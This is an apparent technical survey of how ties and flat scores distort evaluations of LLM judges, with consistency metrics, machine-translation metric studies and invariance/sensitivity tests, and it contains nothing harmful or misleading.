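Equal scores may mean that a judge can't tell two answers apart, or only that its scores don't show the difference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested this by having GPT-5 evaluate 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer separately (pointwise) and by comparing the two directly (pairwise). Pointwise scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, while direct comparison tied on only 3.9%. Recovery was 21.1% with pointwise scoring and 61.2% with direct comparison. The pairwise prompt discouraged ties but did not forbid them.

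The 7,000 pairs included 500 in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful, which inflated the recovery figures. The 3,662 pairs on which the pointwise scores tied but the reference scores differed are a better test. In direct comparison, GPT-5 named a winner on 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 66.3% on the smallest differences to 94.1% on the largest. GPT-5 could therefore detect many differences that were missing from its scores.

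Direct comparison did worse than pointwise scoring in two small tests with four answers per prompt and every pair compared. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 26.2% with scores and 12.3% with comparisons, and the comparisons used 2.4 times as many tokens. On 40 prompts, GPT-5's recovery was 79.8% with scores and 68.6% with comparisons, but this result is hard to interpret because its recovery with scores was only 21.0% on the full set of 5,000 prompts. In a larger exploratory analysis, recovery was higher with comparisons (51.3%) than with scores (20.7%), but almost none of the prompts had a verdict for every pair. The advantage of direct comparison is therefore uncertain for four answers, although it is well supported for two.

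### Using the whole distribution of scores

An evaluator can also recover hidden differences without changing the format. *TrustJudge*, for example, averages all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of keeping only the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives answer X a 50% chance of a 3, a 40% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 2, and gives answer Z a 50% chance of a 3, a 40% chance of a 2 and a 10% chance of a 4. The most likely score is 3 for both answers, but the weighted average is 3.3 for X and 2.7 for Z.

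*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested this average with four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench. The average was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons across several formats. The table shows the results for pointwise scores from 1 to 9 that the judges gave without written reasoning.

| Judge | RewardBench, most likely score | RewardBench, average score | MT-Bench, most likely score | MT-Bench, average score |
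|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 71.9% | 81.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 66.2% | 74.0% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 81.6% |

On RewardBench, nearly all of the improvement for both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B comes from pairs where the most likely scores tied. These were 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and the average score picked the better answer in 72% and 69% of them. This adds about 3.7 points to GPT-4o's accuracy and 6.7 to Llama's. The gains are not an artifact of how the study counts ties, because a tie counts as half a point, the same as a coin flip would give on average.

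The method works less well when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because the judge then usually puts most of its probability on one score. Written reasoning cut the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distributions on RewardBench from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the average raised Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy by 9.2 points without written reasoning, but by only 0.3 points with it. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which some providers do not offer.

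Averaging scores from several runs is a substitute that needs no access to probabilities. When GPT-5 scored each answer five times on 500 prompts, averaging reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29% of prompts. But accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so many of the broken ties gave the wrong winner. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when they were close, achieved most of this gain with 7.7 scores per prompt instead of 20.

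### Finer scales and stretched scores

A finer scale helps if the original was very coarse. When Choi and colleagues changed a three-point scale for dialogue to five points, GPT-4o's marginal reliability for naturalness rose from 0.57 to 0.95. Seven points brought no consistent further gain, and reliability for Llama-4-Maverick fell from 0.94 to 0.81. Because a rating on a finer scale can carry more information about an answer, we should expect some increase in reliability, and that increase doesn't show that the judge agrees better with people.

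A simulation in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* also suggests that the returns from adding more possible scores diminish quickly. With the judge's underlying error held fixed, recovery was 40.8% with five possible scores, 51.1% with ten, 54.9% with 20 and 57.3% with 100.

Real judges may not use the extra scores. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of points on the scale from 9 to 99, ties between GPT-4o's most likely scores rose from 17% of pairs to 20%. Llama-3.1-8B's ties fell from 35% to 24%, but its accuracy barely changed. The finer scale helped more when they used GPT-4o's average score, rounded to the nearest point. Ties then fell from 16% to 3%, and accuracy rose from 85.2% to 86.5%.

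Stretching the scores afterwards cannot separate answers that have the same score. An evaluator could turn scores of 84, 85 and 86 into 20, 50 and 80, but two answers with 85 would both get 50. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* applied order-preserving corrections of this kind to five judges and found almost no change in recovery. Adding answer length to the correction broke ties and raised recovery by 2.6 points on average, but it lowered the judges' accuracy by 3.7 points on pairs with different scores.

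### What bunched scores cost in training

Bunched scores do more harm when a judge supplies rewards, because some training methods learn only from differences between answers to the same prompt. One such method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It generates a group of answers to each prompt and, in its standard form, converts each reward rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

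Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If the judge adds the same score to every reward, the group's mean rises by that amount and the score cancels out of the advantages. If the judge's score is the only reward and never varies, every answer has zero advantage and the model has nothing to learn from.

A constant score can also defeat the purpose of a more complex reward. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained one model to write reasoning that a second, unchanged model used to solve math and coding problems. Their reward was

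R = 0.5V + 0.5su,

where V is the reward for a correct final answer, s is a scoring model's rating of the reasoning, and u is the improvement in the second model's success rate when it has the reasoning. The score s was meant to favor sound reasoning over flawed reasoning that happened to work.

Suppose two pieces of reasoning, one sound and one flawed, both lead to a correct answer, with V = 1 and u = 0.5. If the scoring model gives the sound one a score s of 0.9 and the flawed one 0.3, their rewards are 0.725 and 0.575. If it gives both 0.6, both rewards are 0.65, and sound reasoning no longer earns more than flawed reasoning. A constant s only determines how much weight u receives.

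Han and colleagues trained their scoring model to avoid giving middling scores. They gave it sound and deliberately flawed reasoning about the same problem and applied a penalty of −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻), where s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the better and worse reasoning and σ is the logistic function. The penalty is 0.69 when the scores are equal and falls as s⁺ rises relative to s⁻. On coding problems, three models trained with the full reward scored 2.0 to 2.6 points higher on average than when only correct answers were rewarded. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the scores, because the simpler reward also left out u.

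Nearly constant scores cause a different problem. Suppose the judge that gives a 4 at random 2% of the time supplies the only reward for groups of eight answers. About 85% of groups get eight 3s and provide no signal. In most of the others, one answer gets a 4 and an advantage of 2.65, while the other seven get −0.38. The advantages would be the same if a judge gave one excellent answer a 5 and seven terrible ones a 1, because dividing by the standard deviation makes a random one-point difference count as much as a real four-point one. Rewarding a judge for low score variance across runs could therefore push it toward scores that look stable but give the trained model either no signal or amplified noise.

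## Correcting consistency scores for indecision

Evaluators can correct a consistency score for ties in several ways, and the choice of method can determine which of two judges scores higher. Suppose two judges each compare the same 200 pairs of answers in both orders. Judge H declares a tie in both orders on 180 pairs, names the same winner twice on 12 and reverses itself on 8. Judge D never declares a tie, names the same winner twice on 160 pairs and reverses itself on 40.

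| Measure | Judge H | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| Swap consistency | (180 + 12) / 200 = 0.96 | 160 / 200 = 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.96 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815) = 0.78 | (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60 |
| Decisive consistency | 12 / (12 + 8) = 0.60 | 160 / (160 + 40) = 0.80 |
| Share of all pairs stably resolved | 12 / 200 = 0.06 | 160 / 200 = 0.80 |

H scores higher than D on swap consistency because all 180 of H's ties count as successes. H also scores higher on kappa, the usual correction for chance agreement. D scores higher only on the two measures that give no credit for ties.

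### Why kappa still rewards ties

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two sets of verdicts with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the verdicts in the two orders match. The chance level p_e is the share on which they would match if they were unrelated but each order kept its overall mix of X, Y and tie. Assume that X and Y win equally often. H then ties on 90% of pairs in each order and names X on 5% and Y on 5%, so

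p_e = 0.90² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815.

For D, p_e is 0.50² + 0.50² = 0.50.

Kappa removes the credit for ties that fall at random. If H tied on a random 90% of pairs in each order, and was 60% consistent when it named a winner in both orders, its verdicts would match on 81.6% of pairs but its kappa would be only 0.005. The real H ties on the same 180 pairs both times, far more overlap than chance would produce. If it kept those ties and flipped a coin in each order for the other 20 pairs, its expected kappa would still be about 0.73. H's kappa of 0.78 is therefore very little evidence of its ability to pick a winner.

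Repeating the same ties has some value, since it means that something about the pairs determines when H ties. That may be how close the answers are in quality, or it may be something irrelevant, such as the topic of the question.

Kappa also becomes unreliable when a judge ties on almost every pair, because a single pair can then determine the score. If the judge ties on all 200 pairs, p_o and p_e are both 1, so kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. If it ties on 199 pairs and names the same winner both times on the last, kappa is 1.00. If it reverses itself on that last pair instead, kappa is 0.50.

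### Counting only the winners

Decisive consistency is swap consistency computed only on pairs where the judge names a winner in both orders. It exposes H's weakness, but only 20 of H's pairs qualify. H's verdicts match on 12 of them, and random guessing would produce at least that many matches about 25% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 0.78 for H and from 0.74 to 0.85 for D, so an evaluator should always report the number of pairs behind the score.

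More seriously, a judge can raise its decisive consistency by naming winners only on easy pairs, or by tying in just one of the two orders. A pair tied in only one order fails the ordinary swap test, but decisive consistency leaves it out. A judge that tied in one order wherever it would otherwise have reversed itself would score 1.00.

Dividing by all the pairs closes both loopholes. H stably resolves only 6% of its pairs, and no choice of ties can raise that figure. But this measure counts every tie as a failure, even a correct one. If half of the 200 pairs were truly equal, a perfect judge would score 0.50, the same as a judge that flipped a coin on every pair.

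Subtracting the reversals from the repeated winners removes the reward for guessing, because a coin produces as many of one as the other on average. H scores (12 − 8) / 200 = 0.02 and D scores (160 − 40) / 200 = 0.60. A judge that always ties scores zero, and a coin scores zero on average. The net score gives no credit for correct ties, so it is most useful on pairs that differ in quality.

### Comparing judges at the same coverage

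Comparing judges' consistency is fairer when they are equally decisive, meaning that they name a winner on the same share of pairs. The evaluator ranks each judge's pairs by the judge's confidence, keeps the verdicts with the highest confidence and treats the rest as unresolved. The share of pairs kept is the coverage. Plotting consistency against coverage gives a curve for each judge.

Suppose D's pairs, ranked this way, give the following results:

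| Pairs kept | Coverage | Same winner twice | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most confident | 50% | 95 | 0.95 |
| 160 most confident | 80% | 140 | 0.875 |
| All 200 | 100% | 160 | 0.80 |

A third judge, E, ties on 100 pairs in both orders and picks the same winner in both orders on 90 of the other 100. Its decisive consistency is 0.90, compared with 0.80 for D. But when D is held to E's coverage of 50%, its decisive consistency rises to 0.95, and D can also give verdicts on the remaining 100 pairs.

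The confidence ranking can come from the probabilities the judge assigns to its verdicts or from how often it repeats them. Either measure must be taken from runs separate from the two verdicts under test. If the evaluator kept only the pairs on which those two verdicts matched, every judge would look perfectly consistent.

Judges with equal coverage can still be scored on different pairs, because each keeps the pairs it finds easiest. It therefore also helps to compare them on the pairs that both resolved. Neither comparison would be very informative for H, which names winners on only 20 pairs.

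Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a working system around the same trade-off, although they measured agreement with people rather than consistency. Their system sends each pair to a cheap model, Mistral-7B, and accepts the verdict if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the pair goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict.

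They set the thresholds with 500 pairs that people had already judged. Starting from a very strict threshold, the procedure relaxes it step by step for as long as the upper confidence limit on the rate of disagreement with people stays within the user's target. This gives a 90% chance of meeting the target on new pairs of the same kind. The results on Chatbot Arena trace part of a coverage curve:

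| System | Coverage | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, judging every pair | 100% | 77.8% |
| Three models, target of 80% | 77.6% | 80.2% |
| Three models, target of 85% | 60.9% | 85.2% |

About 90% of 1,000 random splits of the data met both targets, as intended. Simply accepting every verdict for which GPT-4's confidence was at least 85% covered 95.2% of pairs but reached 85% agreement in only 0.1% of the splits.

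Jung and colleagues prompt the model up to five times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and average its probabilities to get a more realistic estimate of confidence. On AlpacaEval, a set of chat answers, this cut GPT-4's average calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095.

The system could abstain for bad reasons, so extra human ratings were collected to check its abstentions. On average, 90.2% of raters sided with the majority on pairs that the system judged, compared with 81.5% on pairs that it declined to judge. The two sets of pairs did not differ significantly in how similar their answers were in length or wording. The abstentions therefore seem to reflect real ambiguity, at least in part.

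An evaluator without human labels could run the same procedure using agreement between the judge's verdicts in the two orders instead of agreement with people. The procedure would then guarantee only consistency, so a judge that confidently prefers longer answers would pass at full coverage.

### Removing the tie option

Forcing judges to name a winner gives them all 100% coverage, so no curve is needed. It also shows why a judge called ties. If H had to choose on its 180 tied pairs and always picked the first slot, its swap consistency would fall to 12/200 = 0.06. If it guessed at random, its expected consistency would be 0.51. If it could detect small differences it had been ignoring, its consistency could stay as high as 0.96.

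The drawback of forcing a verdict is that some ties are correct, and on those pairs the verdict measures only noise or slot preference. For example, swapping the two identical answers in a clone pair leaves the prompt unchanged, so a deterministic judge must pick the same slot again. The evaluator would count this as a reversal because that slot now holds the other answer. The judge would therefore score 0% for consistency on clone pairs, while a judge that flipped a coin would average 50%.

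Yagubyan argues that forced choices also overstate differences in quality. In the study of 29 tasks and 50 runs described earlier, the two judges also scored each answer separately. The scores differed on average by only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet both models usually named a winner.

Both printed prompts allow a tie, so these verdicts weren't forced. GPT-4.1-mini mostly declared ties on three tasks, and its flip rate reached 56% on one of them, which would be impossible with only two verdicts. The finding is therefore that the judges seldom used the tie option on closely matched answers.

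A small gap in scores is also weak evidence that the answers were equally good. The two answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room for a difference to show, and GPT-5 could often pick the better of two answers it had scored the same. It is safer to conclude that the choice of winner doesn't show how much better that answer is. A judge may prefer one answer in all 50 runs because of a single slightly better sentence.

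The evidence of slot preference in the same study is harder to interpret. Yagubyan infers that GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer from the fact that A won the majority on 21 of the 29 tasks. But A also labels the answers GPT-4o-mini wrote, and the study shuffled the order between runs. If A means those answers, the result may show that the judge preferred its own writing. If A instead means the first slot, then on some tasks the judge picked that slot all 50 times regardless of which answer was in it, and its perfect repeatability on those tasks was degenerate.

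### Repeating the comparison

Repeated trials can reduce the noise in forced verdicts. Yagubyan drew smaller samples from the 50 runs and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single run matched 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took three runs, and reaching 95% took 11. But on the 15 least stable tasks, reaching 90% agreement took 15 runs, and even 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%.

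Setting the temperature to 0 is cheaper but doesn't remove all the variation. It cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.9% to 7.9%.

Majority voting cannot correct a judge's preference for a position if the answers stay in the same order, because a judge that always picks the first answer will favor it 50 votes to 0. If each answer comes first in half of the votes, the same judge splits them 25 to 25. When two answers are equally good, voting can also make noise look like a firm preference, since an odd number of votes always produces a winner if the judge can't declare a tie.

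The evaluator can solve this by deciding what counts as a tie. One rule is to count a task as a tie unless the votes differ significantly from an even split, which with 50 runs requires at least 33 votes for one answer. Based on the published flip rates, GPT-4o-mini would have a winner on 24 of the 29 tasks under this rule, and GPT-4.1-mini on 21. The rule applies the same standard to every judge, however prone the judge is to ties. But the required share of votes shrinks as the number of runs grows, to about 53% with 1,000 runs. A fixed share, such as two thirds, is therefore better for comparing judges tested with different numbers of runs.

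### How machine translation research handled ties

Researchers in machine translation had already encountered this problem with automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks these metrics each year by how well their scores agree with human ratings. Some of the metrics are AI judges, such as GEMBA, which prompts a GPT model for a score.

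*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) showed that the treatment of ties could reverse the ranking of metrics. GEMBA with GPT-4 gave two translations of the same sentence equal scores in 69.6% of English–German pairs, while a metric called Metric-X did so in 0.7%. Human raters tied on 53% of pairs, mostly because both translations were free of errors.

WMT had used several versions of Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Let C be the number of pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Let T_m be the pairs tied only by the metric, T_h those tied only by the raters, and T_hm those tied by both. Two of the versions are

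τ₁₀ = (C − D − T_m) / (C + D + T_m)

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)).

Deutsch and colleagues proposed accuracy with credit for correct ties instead:

acc = (C + T_hm) / (C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm).

The table gives each metric's score and its rank among 18.

| Metric | Pairs tied | τ₁₀ | τ_b | acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 0.381 (1st) | 0.270 (4th) | 0.605 (1st) |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | −0.459 (16th) | 0.281 (2nd) | 0.582 (4th) |
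| GEMBA with GPT-4 | 69.6% | −0.367 (15th) | 0.322 (1st) | 0.573 (6th) |
| Same score for everything | 100% | −1.000 (18th) | 0.000 (17th) | 0.534 (18th) |

The τ₁₀ measure counts a metric's tie as an error whenever the raters preferred one translation. Like the share of pairs stably resolved, it rewards guessing. Breaking all of MaTESe's ties at random raised its score from −0.459 to about 0.15.

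τ_b has a flaw similar to that of decisive consistency. WMT calculated it separately for each source sentence and averaged the results. If a metric gave every translation of a sentence the same score, τ_b was undefined and the sentence dropped out of the average. MaTESe's 0.281 therefore covered 773 sentences, while Metric-X's 0.270 covered 1,133. On MaTESe's 773 sentences, Metric-X scored higher, at 0.296. Deutsch and colleagues could also raise Metric-X's score substantially by rounding its output into a few coarse levels, which removed the hardest sentences from the average. Averaging kappa over separate questions would create the same loophole for AI judges.

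Accuracy with credit for ties counts every pair, but a constant metric still scores 0.534 because the raters tied on about 53% of pairs. A score of 0.605 is therefore only 0.071 higher than a constant metric's.

### Calibrating the tie threshold

Accuracy with ties unfairly penalizes metrics that report many decimal places, because they almost never produce exact ties. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added tie calibration. For each metric, they treat score differences up to a threshold ε as ties and choose the ε that gives the highest accuracy. The best threshold for GEMBA was 4 points with GPT-4 and 15 with GPT-3.5.

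The same method could turn an AI judge's scores or probabilities into ties, but only if the evaluator has trustworthy labels that include ties. Without such labels, choosing the ε that gives the highest swap consistency would produce the indecision the calibration was meant to correct, because a large enough ε turns every verdict into a tie and makes the consistency score perfect.

Even with human labels, the method can favor fine-grained scores over coarse ones. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) took a version of GEMBA with coarse scores and added random noise that was too small to reverse any two different scores but broke exact ties. If the test data had contained no human ties, the noisy copy would have ranked second and the original second to last. Calibration can merge fine scores into ties when that improves the result,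 but it cannot split scores that are already tied.

Choosing the threshold on separate data does not fully solve this. A threshold works on new data only if ties are about as common there, but in the Chinese–English data the share of human ties rose from 23% in 2021 to 41% in 2022. Perrella and colleagues still prefer separate data because it at least prevents a metric from being fitted to the ties in the test data.

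### Empty judges as a check on the test

Perrella and colleagues also built sentinel metrics, which lack the information needed to judge translations. One is given only the source sentence, so it gives every translation of that sentence the same score. A sound test should rank it last. But when WMT's method pooled all the Chinese–English translations, this sentinel's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.540, compared with 0.449 for the GPT-4 judge, because it had learned which sentences are hard to translate. When translations were compared only with others of the same sentence, the sentinel's correlation was zero and the GPT-4 judge's was 0.434.

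Another sentinel is given only the translation, so it can judge fluency but not whether the meaning is right. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, report that accuracy with ties still ranked it 6th of 26 metrics on the English–German data from 2024. They propose instead to correlate differences in metric scores with differences in human scores, using only pairs of translations of the same sentence. Large human differences then count for more than small ones, and the sentinel drops to 16th. The source-only sentinel gets 0.429 for accuracy with ties, almost the same as the 0.431 of BLEU, a long-established metric. Under the new measure, that sentinel gets zero, because DiIanni and Deutsch assign zero wherever constant scores leave the correlation undefined. However, a single extreme score can distort the new measure.

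Anyone designing a consistency test for AI judges should first run some empty judges through it, as JudgeSense did with simple rules when rebuilding its benchmark. The table shows the average scores of five empty judges on this section's measures when slots and winners are balanced.

| Judge | Swap consistency | Kappa | Decisive consistency | Stable winners minus reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
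| Always a tie, or a constant score converted to pairs | 1.00 | Undefined | Undefined | 0 |
| Always the first slot | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Coin flip on every pair | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Random, with ties 90% of the time | 0.815 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| H's ties, with coin flips elsewhere | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Judge H | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Judge D | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

On pairs that differ in quality, a judge that ignores the answers, such as one that always picks the first slot, should score no higher than a coin flip. A judge that always ties should get a zero or an explicit note that it named no winners, and the evaluator should not leave it out of an average. If the test includes pairs that deserve a tie, the always-tie judge should get credit for exactly those pairs, so the designer should publish what share of the test they make up.

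The random judge used as a baseline should tie as often as the judge being tested. H's swap consistency of 0.96 looks excellent next to the 0.50 of a coin flip, but a judge that ties as often as H and otherwise picks at random gets 0.95.

A low consistency score can result from the answers being marked as well as from the judge's errors, so it is useful to compare it with the score an error-free judge would get. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists whose correct marks were known. KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently the items on a test rank the people who take it, was 0.5223 for the judge's marks, 4.72% of which were wrong, and 0.5231 for the correct marks. Someone who saw only the first figure might have blamed the judge for it. In simulations with the same error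 rate, changing only the spread of quality among the answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68, through the same range restriction that affects other reliability ratios.

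## Testing whether the verdict changes when it should

Correcting a consistency score for ties can show that a judge rarely picks a winner, but not whether its verdicts respond to quality. Repeating a test, rewording the instructions or changing the layout doesn't change the right verdict, so a judge that gives the same verdict to everything passes all of these checks. Detecting such a judge requires cases where the right verdict changes. The swap test, which reverses the order of the two responses, catches a judge that always picks whichever response comes first, but not one that always declares a tie.

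The practice of pairing the two kinds of test comes from CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*. Its invariance tests make a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the name of a city in a tweet about an airline, and require the same output. Its directional expectation tests make a change with a known effect. Neither kind needs labels, because each compares two outputs of the same program. CheckList also includes an early swap test, which reverses the order of two questions and checks whether the program still gives the same answer on whether they are duplicates.

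A program that always gives the same rating can pass some directional tests. One of CheckList's tests adds a phrase such as "You are lame" to a tweet and requires that the program's sentiment rating not become more positive. Google's commercial program failed 34.6% of these tests in 2019 and a version of the language model BERT failed none, but a program that rated every tweet neutral would also have failed none. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) generate a similar test for AI judges. The test adds a belittling sentence to a text and requires that the toxicity score not fall, so a constant score passes. They therefore list dynamic range as a separate requirement, though it would be simpler to require the score to rise.

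### Invariance and sensitivity

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* applies this pair of tests to AI judges and gives each a score. Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on an item x, and let T be an edit to that item. Invariance is

S = P(J(Tx) = J(x)) for edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged,

and sensitivity is

R = P(J(Tx) ≠ J(x)) for edits that change it.

Suppose a user wants a runny yolk and the answer recommends boiling the egg for six minutes. Moving the cold-water step to a new line is an edit of the first kind. Changing six minutes to twelve is an edit of the second kind, because the yolk would no longer be runny.

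A good judge has S and R close to 1. For a constant judge, J(Tx) always equals J(x), so it scores (1, 0). A judge that changes its verdict after every edit scores (0, 1). The study also proves that every combination of S and R is logically possible, so R can take any value even when S is high. The proof uses a hypothetical judge that can identify which kind of edit it faces and changes its verdict with whatever probability is needed, so it doesn't show how the two scores relate in real judges.

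The average of S and R is 0.5 for both empty judges, and the study shows that any symmetric summary must score them equally. The harmonic mean gives both of them zero, so the study goes too far in concluding that no single number can separate a valid judge from an empty one. The harmonic mean's weakness is a judge that flips a coin between two verdicts, which has S = R = 0.5 and so scores 0.5.

A better single number is R − (1 − S), the rate of changed verdicts after meaningful edits minus the rate after harmless ones. It is zero for all three judges because their verdicts change equally often after both kinds of edit. It still doesn't show whether a judge changes its verdicts too rarely or too often, so S and R are worth reporting separately.

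### Comparing judges at equal invariance

A judge that changes its verdict at the slightest difference will have a high R and a low S, while one that changes its verdict less readily will have the reverse. Comparing R alone would favor the first judge even if the second were better at telling meaningful edits from harmless ones. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* therefore compares judges at matched values of S.

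This requires control over how readily each judge changes its verdict, which companies that sell access to closed models rarely provide. The study therefore asks each judge for a grade and applies its own cutoff. Suppose a judge gives a claim 7 points, a reformatted copy 6 and an exaggerated copy 4, and the evaluator accepts every claim that scores above the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Reformatted copy | Exaggerated copy | Result |
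|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | Verdict changes | Verdict changes | S = 0, R = 1 |
| 5 | Verdict stays | Verdict changes | S = 1, R = 1 |
| 3 | Verdict stays | Verdict stays | S = 1, R = 0 |

Over many claims, moving the cutoff traces a curve of R against S. If a judge gives everything the same grade, every cutoff produces (1, 0), so there is no curve. Judges that use few grades have few points on their curves. The seven judges in the study had between two and nine usable points each.

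### Seven judges compared

In the study, seven judges assessed whether scientific claims in four domains went further than their evidence. Some of the meaningful edits widened what a claim covered, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more forceful by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". The harmless edits changed the formatting, formality or clause order.

One family of models wrote the edits and a second checked them. Three annotators then decided whether either sentence in each pair claimed more than the evidence allowed, without knowing which one was the edit. They agreed with one another 85% of the time, and confirmed 246 of 288 meaningful edits but only 96 of 190 harmless ones. Nearly all the unconfirmed harmless edits had lengthened the claim, and the annotators disagreed too often about whether the added detail changed its meaning. The test used only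 confirmed edits, and the judges came from model families that had neither written nor checked them.

An earlier version of the pipeline kept a meaningful edit only if a model classified the edited claim as broader. That model rejected all 12 of the more forceful claims it was given, often describing the change as real but unimportant. A test built this way would keep only the edits that models already detect, making judges look more sensitive than they are.

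With cutoffs chosen to keep S at 0.90 or above, the seven judges averaged S = 0.945 and R = 0.319. They kept the same verdict after nearly all harmless edits, but also after about two thirds of the edits that should have changed it.

| Judge | S | R | R − (1 − S) | Same grade when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.478 | 41% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.353 | 83% |
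| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.376 | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.267 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.151 | 68% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.147 | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.072 | 97% |

The last column shows that a retest could mislead someone choosing a judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive of the seven judges and the least likely to repeat its grade. Llama 4 Scout repeated its grade 97% of the time but changed its verdict after only 9% of meaningful edits. Random variation doesn't explain Claude's lead, because it would also have changed Claude's verdicts after harmless edits, and Claude changed only 8% of those.

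Strengthening a quantifier, as from "some" to "all", changed 44.5% of the judges' verdicts, while removing a hedge changed 21.0%. All seven judges responded more often to broadening a claim than to making it more forceful, although the difference for Llama 4 Scout was negligible.

The figure of 0.319 may not apply to the strongest current judges, because most of the seven are small or inexpensive models. A cutoff also hides score changes that don't cross it, such as a fall from 7 to 5 when the cutoff is 4. On the other hand, R counts any change of verdict, even one in the wrong direction. The values of S are only roughly matched, and Nemotron's lead over Gemini in R disappears once its extra changes after harmless edits are subtracted.

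The study predicts that majority voting and panels of judges would raise S without raising R, but it has not yet run that experiment.

### Earlier tests of sensitivity

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) measured both sensitivity and invariance in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, so *A Judge Should Know What Changed* is incorrect in stating, two years later, that no earlier work on judges was known to have measured sensitivity. Their benchmark, FBI, contains 1,884 answers with a planted fault, such as a wrong number or an ignored instruction, and 516 answers with changes that should not affect the score. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the original answers and planted the faults, and students checked every one.

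The table restates some of their results as S and R, weighting each type of fault by its number of cases. Where the judge had a reference answer, the verdict counts as changed if the judge withheld full marks.

| Judge and prompt | S | R | R − (1 − S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, score with explanation | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with a scoring rubric | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with a reference answer | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
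| Llama 3 70B, with a reference answer | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

Doddapaneni and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 Turbo scored single answers better with simple prompts than with a rubric, because the rubric made it miss more faults. But with the simple prompt it also changed its score after 29% of harmless edits, compared with 4% with the rubric. If we subtract those changes, the rubric does slightly better, a reversal of the kind that matching S guards against. Llama 3 70B behaved much like the judge that changes its verdict after every edit. It withheld full marks from 97% of the faulty answers, but also from 87% of the sound ones.

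*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) also tests both whether a judge's verdict changes when it should and whether it otherwise stays the same. The harness rewrites an answer so that the correct label flips, and it also makes changes to layout and wording that should not affect the label. *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, a newer study that cites the harness, adds a comparison at matched invariance and uses blinded annotators to set the direction of each edit.

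### Where cases with a known direction come from

Building these cases takes less work than collecting gold labels for everything a judge will see, because the evaluator only has to know that one version is worse than another, not how good either is. Evaluators can establish which version is worse in several ways, each with its own assumptions.

A test that plants an error in an answer assumes that the error is real and matters for the criterion. Ludwick and Hsiao point out that adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but raise a score for coverage. The test also assumes that the edit was made as instructed. When Claude Opus 5 wrote Ludwick and Hsiao's test cases, a panel of GPT-5.2 runs accepted 57% of the planned cases as valid. Most of the failures came from edits that didn't make the intended change or from tests that didn't suit the criterion. If the rejected edits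 had stayed in the test and had no effect on quality, even a perfect judge would have had a sensitivity of 0.57.

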